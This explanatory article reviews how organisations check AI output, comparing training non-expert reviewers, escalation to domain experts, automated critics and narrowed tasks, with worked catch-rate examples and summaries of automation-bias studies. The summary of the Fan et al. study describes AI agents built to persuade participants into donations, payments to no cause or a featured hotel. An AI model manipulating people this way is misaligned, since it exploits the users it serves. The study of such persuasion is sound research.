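# Checking AI output: training non-expert reviewers, or using experts and automated critics

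## What has to be decided when AI output is checked

Checking AI output means judging whether a text, a calculation or a piece of code from an AI system is sound enough to rely on. This is necessary because language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions in almost any field fluently and confidently, and some of the answers are wrong. Employers could once assume that whoever wrote a legal note or a budget forecast knew something about law or budgets. An employee with an AI assistant can now produce either without that knowledge, so somebody has to decide who checks the result and how thoroughly.

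Stein's opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes an ordinary case in which an office worker wants to know whether a contract clause would hold up. The worker asks an AI assistant, gets a confident explanation that cites legal precedents, reads it quickly and sends an email based on it. A notice on the screen advises asking a professional, but the worker doesn't. The sender cannot tell if the explanation is wrong, and the recipient may well assume that the sender can.

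TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* reports a survey of 2,000 UK workers in which 24% said they verify AI answers before acting on them, and 39% had acted on an answer that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. O'Reilly, which sells training, commissioned the survey. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees in a global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Respondents described their own habits and were asked different questions in the two studies, so the percentages show little more than that a lot of AI output goes unchecked.

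The office has four ways to respond, and it can combine them.

An organization can train its existing staff to check AI output. Staff who check output in a field where they have no professional training are non-expert reviewers. For example, training aims to help a non-expert reviewer of a contract clause catch more errors without turning them into a lawyer.

An office can send an output to a domain expert, someone professionally qualified in the output's field. Passing an output from the first check to an expert is called escalation. Most offices don't have enough lawyers to escalate everything, so they need a routing signal, which is information used to decide which outputs to escalate, such as the contract's value or the AI system's own confidence.

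One option is to add an automated critic, a second AI system that looks for errors in the output of the first. A critic can check every answer at any hour. But the two systems may have shared errors, which the critic misses because it fails in the same way as the first system.

An organization can also narrow the task until the output is easy to check. Instead of asking the assistant whether a clause is enforceable, staff might use it only to find and quote the termination clause, which anyone can compare with the contract.

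### Counting what a check catches

Comparing these options requires a way to score a check. Suppose the office's staff collect 1,000 AI answers, of which 100 are flawed, and an untrained non-expert reviews them all. The reviewer flags 40 of the flawed answers and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Later sections reuse these invented numbers to compare every option on the same workload.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
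|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All answers | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that a reviewer or critic flags, here 40%. A false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer flags as flawed. The example has 90 of those, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Remaining errors are flawed outputs that pass every check and that someone then uses. The example leaves 60 of them, provided that somebody deals properly with the 40 that the reviewer caught. A caught error also remains if whoever receives the flag accepts the output unchanged.

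Only 40 of the 130 flags, or 31%, are right, which is discouraging for the person who receives them. Checking helps people who read approved answers, though less than they might think. Of the 870 approved answers, 60 are flawed, or 6.9%, compared with 10% with no check.

Real reviewers are imperfect at this too, even in a field they know. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people to review the scores an AI system had given to teaching videos, after replacing some of the scores with wrong ones. The reviewers rated how far they agreed with each score. In a random pairing of a planted error with a sound score, they agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewers all had teaching experience and instructions to verify the scores rather than copy them, and *EduPanel* excluded any planted error that took outside knowledge to spot.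 The figure is rough because there were only 26 planted errors, but there is little reason to expect untrained people checking legal answers to do better.

Telling the reviewer to be more suspicious isn't enough, because a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by flagging everything. A reviewer who flags all 1,000 answers catches all 100 errors, but the lawyer receives the same answers as without a reviewer. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) admits making this mistake in a program that scored AI coding agents on how much relevant material they returned. The scoring rule, which Jarmak withdrew after a day, would have given a perfect score to an agent that returned the entire code repository.

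A reviewer who flags nothing gives the right verdict on all 900 sound answers, for an accuracy of 90%. The reviewer in the example is right about 40 flawed answers and 810 sound ones, 850 in all, for an accuracy of 85%. A manager who ranked the two by accuracy would prefer the one who catches no flaws. Jarmak recommends reporting the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes and shifts whenever flawed outputs become more or less common.

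The catch rate and the false-alarm rate usually rise together, because a reviewer who flags an answer at the slightest doubt catches more flawed answers but also stops more sound ones. The right threshold depends on how many second looks the office can handle, and Jarmak suggests starting from that limit. If the office can handle false alarms on at most 5% of sound outputs, it should set the threshold there and then see what catch rate it gets. In the example, 5% would be 45 false alarms. The reviewer raises 90, so they would have to flag fewer answers and would presumably catch fewer than 40 errors.

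The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were flawed, the same reviewer, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, would catch 4 errors and raise 99 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of the flags would be right. The same is true of automated checkers. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of language models on calculations in medical physics, one checker caught 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of the correct results. If only 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from the other seven models in the test would point to a real error, which would give people good reason to stop reading them.

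Published tests sometimes report how many errors a checker catches but not how many false alarms it raises. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems over them. Single systems caught between 30 and 71 of the errors, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak acknowledges not measuring false alarms. An office deciding whether to buy such a system would need to know whether the 93 catches came with a handful of false alarms or with hundreds.

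False alarms matter this much because they use up checking capacity, the number of outputs that an organisation can properly review in a given time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can review 48 answers in an eight-hour day and needs about 21 working days for all 1,000. Rechecking the 90 false alarms then takes another 15 hours, possibly of a lawyer's time. The number of outputs to check also tends to grow as staff use AI for more of their work.

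### Why a reviewer misses an error

The counts in the example do not show why the reviewer missed 60 errors, and an office that misjudges the cause will pay for the wrong remedy.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of using AI at work, and why they had or hadn't thought critically about the results. To explain why they hadn't, 83 people described trusting or relying on the AI, 58 described difficulty inspecting its answers, often because they did not know the subject, and 44 cited a lack of time. These counts come from what people chose to write down, so they don't show which cause lets the most errors through. People who trust an AI system too much are also badly placed to report it.

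Lack of knowledge best explains the contract clause. Stein separates two difficulties. A person may not know what a good answer looks like, and so judge by fluency and layout. Or they may never notice that anything is wrong, and so have no reason to look again. The second difficulty is a problem for any office that tells staff to ask a lawyer when in doubt, because the sender of the email had no doubts.

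AI help does not fully close the knowledge gap between specialists and outsiders. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG, a large UK firm, that tested when AI lets people from one occupation do another's tasks as fast and as well. According to the researchers' account in Fortune (2026), staff outlined an article and then wrote it, some with the firm's AI tools and some without. They included data scientists and software developers, whose jobs did not involve writing content. The "wall" is the point beyond which AI no longer closes the gap between specialists and outsiders. The experiment tested producing work, not checking it, but someone who cannot bring a draft up to a specialist's standard with AI help seems unlikely to spot where a finished draft falls short of it.

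A reviewer may also know enough and run out of time. One salesperson in the survey by Lee and colleagues had a daily quota to meet, used AI to save time, and had little left to think about the result. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If an output contains an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Let κ be five minutes. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each answer then finds 86% of the errors, one who spends five finds 63%, and one who spends two and a half finds 39%, almost exactly the catch rate in the example. So a 40% catch rate is what one would expect from a competent person in a hurry. The formula also implies that enough time will uncover anything. That is reasonable for a figure miscopied from a company's accounts, and wrong for a point of law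 that the reviewer has never heard of.

Reviewers who trust AI output too much stop checking early, even when they have the time and knowledge to continue. They then accept wrong output, a problem called overreliance, or automation bias in medicine and aviation. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six, and would look like the better analyst if only time were measured. Lijo then tested misplaced trust with an AI system as the reviewer, so the result only suggests how people would behave. When the reviewer's instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. When the instructions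 gave the true rate, it passed no wrong figures.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, and secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because trusting the AI helped when it was right, telling staff to distrust everything is poor advice.

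Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people decide whether they know enough to answer a question. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, which the researchers had chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, they declined 32% of the time without AI and 2% when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. When participants won or lost ten cents per answer, correct answers with AI rose to 17%, about half the rate of people without AI who had the same incentive. Answering film questions for ten cents is very different from reviewing a contract, and an AI that is almost always wrong is a harsher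 test than most offices face. But the reluctance to say "I don't know" seems likely to carry over, because escalation often depends on a reviewer being willing to admit it.

Each of the four options addresses some of these causes more than others. Training can teach staff how often AI answers are wrong and what the mistakes look like, so it mainly affects trust; a short course adds only a little legal knowledge. An expert has the knowledge but usually the least time. An automated critic saves reading time, but reviewers can trust it too much as well. Narrowing the task reduces the knowledge and time each check needs. On this last option, Lijo's model predicts that output that is easier to verify, because it comes with sources or tests, should let fewer errors through. It also predicts that a more accurate AI should mainly make the work faster, because reviewers who know about the improvement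 will check less.

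## What training teaches a non-expert reviewer

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the usual case for training, which is that people who understand how AI systems work and what they can and can't do will make better decisions about when to rely on them. People tend to misjudge what an AI system can do, and a course could correct some of those mistakes. It might explain in plain words how well a system performs, because a score of 85% on a technical test means little to most users.

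As an argument for training non-expert reviewers, this needs four premises:

1. People can learn to spot errors in AI output.
2. The skill carries over from the course to new tasks.
3. The skill lasts.
4. The course is cheap.

The course is cheap only if the skill also transfers to other kinds of documents and lasts. If practice on contracts doesn't help reviewers check budgets, the office needs two courses, and if the skill fades within a few months, the office has to keep repeating both.

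What the course teaches also matters. A course in general caution addresses misplaced trust by teaching staff that AI answers can be wrong however confident they sound. A course in typical errors teaches them where to look, for example at the legal precedents an assistant cites, which helps reviewers who would never have noticed that anything was wrong. A course in the subject itself, such as contract law, addresses lack of knowledge. None of these courses gives a hurried reviewer more time, though a reviewer who knows where errors tend to be may need less.

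### General caution

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high-school seniors to read one of two texts. The control group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The trained group spent about four minutes reading that introduction and an explanation of how the model predicts text, what its limitations are and how to use it sensibly. Both groups then worked through eight math puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT that they could use or reject. Four of the answers were wrong.

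The trained students rejected 51% of the wrong answers and the untrained students 44%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. But the trained students also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% for the untrained students, and that difference was statistically significant. If the text changed both rates by these amounts, reviewers checking the 1,000 answers in the office example would catch about 7 more errors and raise about 160 more false alarms.

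After rejecting a wrong answer, students had to solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, they succeeded in only 22 of 69 cases, although the puzzles came from a set for seventh and eighth graders. A reviewer who can reject a wrong answer but can't correct it needs somebody to escalate to. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones.

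Four minutes of reading is little training, but Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce the acceptance of wrong AI advice (Chiang and Yin, 2021; Morrill and Noetel, 2023). They suggest that people may trust a chatbot differently from the simulated AI systems used in those experiments. Chiang and Yin's text may also have worked better because it gave a specific warning that the system performed worse on unfamiliar data.

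Simply telling people to be skeptical seems to do little good. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, in which the German research group TRR 318 describes its own work, covers two experiments by Peters and Scharlau. Participants classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI system, and the researchers made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Calls for skepticism did not improve the participants' performance and tended to lower it.

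A lesson can have a more selective effect if it teaches people which questions are risky. Ayre, Taba and colleagues gave Australian adults without a university education one of two brief lessons, an animation or a set of images (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*). Both lessons lowered people's intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions and left their intention to ask lower-risk ones unchanged. An office could use something similar to teach staff which questions should go to a lawyer from the start. However, the trial measured what people said they would do, and none of them had to find an error.

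*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested training for a different skill, resisting persuasion by AI. In the study, 274 American adults either watched a video about the history of AI or played a game in which they acted as a language model in training. The players predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between answers as a reward system would. Each participant then interacted with an AI agent that tried to get a charity donation, get money for no particular cause, or steer them toward a featured hotel.

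The players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half of the video group had been persuaded, that would mean about 37% of the players were. The result was only just statistically significant, and Fan and colleagues measured it in the same session as the lesson. It is also weak evidence about catching errors, because donating to Save the Children isn't a mistake, and a person can refuse to give money without knowing anything about the subject. Some of the effect may be plain wariness, since persuasion fell in the charity scenario too. However, among people who did pay, the players gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no cause than the video group did, though these subgroups were small.

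### Typical errors

Teaching reviewers a model's typical errors is meant to make them doubt output they would otherwise trust, as the sender of the contract email did. This works only if the errors fall into patterns that people can remember.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it, so a ratio of 0.5 means the model gets one in three of those answers wrong. They applied both to 4,900 school math problems, sorted by the skill required, and set one skill aside as an outlier. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors.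 The more capable GPT-4o had a ratio that high on only one skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

If the office's assistant were like GPT-4o on those problems, a reviewer who had learned its one pattern perfectly would know to look hard at only about 11 of the 100 flawed answers. Both models are old, and errors in legal answers may cluster more than errors in school math. But if better models make fewer errors that people can describe in advance, this sort of lesson will become less useful.

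People also have to apply the patterns correctly. In a 2023 study recounted by Stringham and colleagues, Mozannar and colleagues taught people a model's failure patterns and then had them work with its help. The teaching improved their accuracy with an image-recognition system but not on exam questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues think accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone can know that the AI is probably wrong and still have no better answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use AI for each of 20 exam questions, taught them the patterns, and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at anticipating whether the model would fail.

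That measure suits an office in which reviewers flag errors and experts correct them. But the evidence is weak. Stringham and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. They also recruited only doctoral students in language technology and the students' friends. Results varied by subject. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues suspect that people applied warnings to the wrong questions.

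A course can also make people better at using AI without making them better at checking its output. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

About half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong: the spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes held crucial details. The right answer came from 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training materials.

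The graders also rated the trained group's answers the most coherent, giving them 7.3 on average, compared with 6.9 for the untrained GPT-4 group and 5.9 for consultants without AI. Trained consultants took the least time, about 26 minutes, compared with 31 for the untrained GPT-4 group and 38 for those without AI. According to MIT Sloan, Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, said AI users were less accurate because people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. Better prompts may also have produced more convincing wrong answers. The accuracy gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be partly luck. By a simple comparison of proportions, a gap that large would appear about one time in twelve even if the training materials made no difference.

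On creative and analytical tasks that GPT-4 could do well, the same materials slightly improved the quality of the work. But the consultants couldn't easily tell which kind of task they had, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might solve the brand case easily, so the experiment is best read as a historical result. It is still a reason for an office to ask whether a course on AI includes practice in finding wrong answers.

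### Training people who know the subject

None of the experiments above taught the subject itself. The nearest evidence comes from people who had already studied it and then took a course on AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial that ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025. The participants were 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional diagnostic resources.

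Qazi and colleagues randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's suggestions unchanged, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

The group with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and in 76.1% with planted errors.

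These averages probably understate the harm in the cases that contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 23 points. The averages also include participants who didn't look at the suggestions. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training worked, because both groups received it. It measured how much the AI's errors still hurt physicians' performance after training. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points to the same errors, the training prevented about half of the damage, but if they would have lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it prevented none. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's protocol, gives the aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias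 among physicians, which this design can do. A 2026 trial has since tested warning signals on AI-trained physicians, but those signals are a change to reviewers' tools rather than their training.

The participants were also domain experts. Non-experts with the same 20 hours of training would presumably have done worse, because they would have had less medical knowledge to help them recognize wrong suggestions. Half of the suggestions in one group were wrong, far more than most offices should expect, so the trial doesn't show how alert trained people stay when errors are rare.

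In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, and then a diagnostic case. The 185 students in the sample ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained the most.

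The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy fell both reported more influence than those whose accuracy did not change. So students had some sense that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not of whether the change was for the better, which makes their ratings a poor basis for deciding when to escalate. This pilot doesn't measure the effect of training, because all of the students had heard the lecture.

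So a sizeable gap remained even with subject knowledge and 20 hours of training on AI. Subject knowledge still helps, and the next section's comparisons of experts with laypeople show how much. But no course that an office could fit around people's jobs would give them a physician's knowledge.

### Transfer and duration

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested students some time after a lesson, on tasks the lesson had not covered. The lesson was a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. It explained how language models work and fail, then had students practice on subjects that were not in the later test. Students predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

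Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers did not tell the students that three of the six prompts left out information the model needed. The trained students accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for the untrained students. When trained students accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained students. The trained students' judgments of whether an answer was correct also corresponded more closely to the quality of the prompt. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the untrained students.

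This is the most encouraging result for training, and the practice may partly explain it, since reading a text doesn't provide any. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, so the trained classes may have been better at science already. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The kind of error the students faced was also fairly easy to spot, because anyone can compare a prompt with the problem and see that something is missing. Clerc and colleagues left out checking facts against outside sources, which the worker with the contract clause needed to do.

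*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) is less encouraging about transfer. Trainees in a robotics program, who at first came from the Navy and community colleges, improved clearly on the quizzes after each unit but not significantly on two broader tests of AI literacy. The first group had only 13 trainees, so the researchers could have missed a modest gain.

Questionnaires are an even worse guide than quizzes to how people behave. Clerc and colleagues found that students' descriptions of their attitudes and habits did not predict how they behaved with the chatbot. Puppart and Aru's trained students said they were better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they turned down more of its correct answers. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with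 it more than novices did. This correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. To find out whether a course worked, an office should mix some known errors and some correct answers into the staff's ordinary checking, count the errors caught and the false alarms, and repeat the test a few months later.

None of these experiments comparing trained with untrained people tested them more than two days after the lesson. There are reasons beyond ordinary forgetting to expect the benefit to fade. Lessons in typical errors depend on the model. In the math problems that Stringham and colleagues studied, GPT-4o had one error pattern above their cutoff, Claude 3 Opus had four and Claude 3 Sonnet had seven, so staff who learned one model's patterns would need new lessons when the office changed its assistant. Lessons in general caution don't depend on the model in the same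 way, but they are the kind most likely to produce false alarms. Reviewers' own abilities may decline too. MIT Media Lab, drawing on a study of how people detect misinformation, warns that AI tools which mainly provide quick answers may improve short-term performance at the expense of people's own thinking.

### The evidence for each premise

People probably can learn to spot some AI errors. The evidence comes mainly from lessons that named specific weaknesses or included practice, and the errors often took little knowledge to spot. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned the lesson, then counted both the wrong answers that people accepted and the right answers that they rejected. The clear change was in the right answers rejected. Their lesson was the shortest, so a longer course with practice might well do better, but none of these experiments tested one on non-experts reviewing legal or medical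 answers.

The French workshop offers some evidence that training transfers to new tasks, though its classes were not randomized. Other trainees showed gains only on the course quizzes. Stringham and colleagues' participants got worse on some subjects when they tried to apply what they had learned. Habits such as asking a follow-up question seem likely to carry over better than lists of errors.

The premise that the skill lasts has two days of evidence behind it.

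A four-minute training text may do little except raise false alarms. The physicians' 20-hour course would take each employee as long as 120 ten-minute reviews, not counting any repeats of the course, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the office could do with those hours. An office that relies on a short course is mostly counting on better habits to make up for missing knowledge, which seems unlikely to work for an error like the one in the contract clause.

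## How much better domain experts are at catching AI errors

The argument for having domain experts check AI output is that they know what a right answer looks like. A contract lawyer reading an AI assistant's explanation of a clause may know how courts have treated similar clauses, and can notice that a cited precedent is about something else, whereas a colleague who has taken a course on AI errors knows only that assistants sometimes get precedents wrong.

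Experts know more than other reviewers, but how much better they are at catching AI errors depends on how well they use that knowledge after seeing a wrong answer. Reviewers usually read the AI's answer before working out their own, and it may sway them. Researchers have tested this, mostly in medicine, by deliberately giving people wrong AI suggestions.

### Experienced and inexperienced radiologists

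*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

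| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups did about equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Moderately experienced radiologists were right only 5 percentage points more often than inexperienced ones. Radiologists may have caught somewhat more errors than these figures show, because those who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose a different wrong rating were also counted as wrong.

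Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cautions that 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. It's hard to say which way a realistic error rate would shift the results, because radiologists who see fewer errors have less reason to watch for them but also less reason to doubt the system when it is right.

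Later studies also find that experience protects reviewers, though they differ on how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, too few to conclude that very experienced readers are immune to AI errors.

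According to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-ray-type images lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, compared radiologists at two stages of their specialist training. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases. Advanced trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did as well with misleading output as with correct output. Even with correct output, the early-stage trainees chose the right BI-RADS category in only 44% of malignant cases, so some of the gap came from lack of skill. The advanced trainees also had more general experience, so the rotation may not fully explain their results. Still, training in the subject seems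 to have helped them more than 20 hours of training on AI helped the physicians in the previous section, who lost accuracy when the AI was wrong.

An AI system can also fail by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained unusually many errors. If the result holds more widely, a lawyer checking an AI summary of risky clauses may be more likely to miss a clause the summary omits than a lawyer reading the contract unaided.

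Experts who are poor at catching an AI system's mistakes can still get better results with it, provided that the mistakes are rare enough. Sánchez also reports on a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening program. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two radiologists reading each image, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI.

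### Tutors and online participants

The experiments above compare people at different stages of a medical career. An office is more likely to be choosing between an expert and a trained outsider, and there is less evidence on that choice.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Both groups judged whether tutors had praised students effectively, which means for something specific, such as effort, rather than with a stock phrase such as "good job". Everyone first worked through guidelines and examples, so the Prolific participants were trained non-expert reviewers.

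Each participant judged five sets of 20 responses. One set came without AI help, and the other four came with a verdict from GPT-4, either alone or with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. The verdict was wrong for four of the 20 responses in each of those four sets.

| What participants saw | Wrong verdicts accepted: tutors | Wrong verdicts accepted: online participants | Right verdicts rejected: tutors | Right verdicts rejected: online participants |
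|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasoning | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

For the set without AI, the figures show how often participants misjudged the responses that GPT-4 would have got wrong and right.

The tutors accepted clearly fewer wrong verdicts in three of the four conditions with AI, by about 10 to 14 percentage points. In the condition with written reasoning but no highlights, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning made participants overall more likely to accept wrong verdicts, so it may have persuaded the tutors as well. But the gap reappeared when highlights were added, and each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per condition,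 so the result from one condition is weak evidence.

Without AI, the tutors judged 70% of the responses correctly and the online participants 71%, so the tutors' professional training also gave them no measurable advantage at the task itself. The tutors did trust the AI less than the online participants did, which led them to reject more of its correct verdicts.

At the verdict-only rates, tutors in the office example would catch 34 of the 100 errors and raise about 185 false alarms, while the online participants would catch about 25 and raise about 120. Across all five conditions, the online participants were slightly more accurate than the tutors, at 75% compared with 71%. Both groups were less accurate than GPT-4's verdicts alone, which were right 80% of the time.

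These tutors were 22 on average, and people can learn about effective praise from a few examples. A similar comparison on contract law would surely favor the lawyers by much more. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a professional title doesn't guarantee an advantage on every task in the field, and that an office may be wasting expert time on outputs that a trained non-expert would judge just as well.

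More senior experts also reject good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence, although both were looking at the same image and may well have been responding to the same shadow. Contextual information that the AI did not have did help the radiologists.

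Sánchez describes a similar result from a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4. An office that relies on expert review should expect some experts to overrule correct answers. Those mistakes may be hard to find because nobody usually checks the expert.

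### Teachers who could see the right grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used a grading task that required almost no subject knowledge. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, then asked them to give their own.

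When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points away from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from an AI system. After statistical adjustment, the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

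The 22% is easy to misread because the AI label added only modestly to a larger problem, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already been shown. A teacher who left the proposed grade unchanged would have been 3 points off, and under either label the average teacher's grade in the harsh case was still about half that far off. Similarly, in an experiment with physicians that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI.

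The extra deference to AI appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between subgroups are uncertain. They suggest that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they saw the AI as competent. But the researchers asked about competence only after the grading, and teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the human colleague. Perceived competence may explain why some teachers deferred, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

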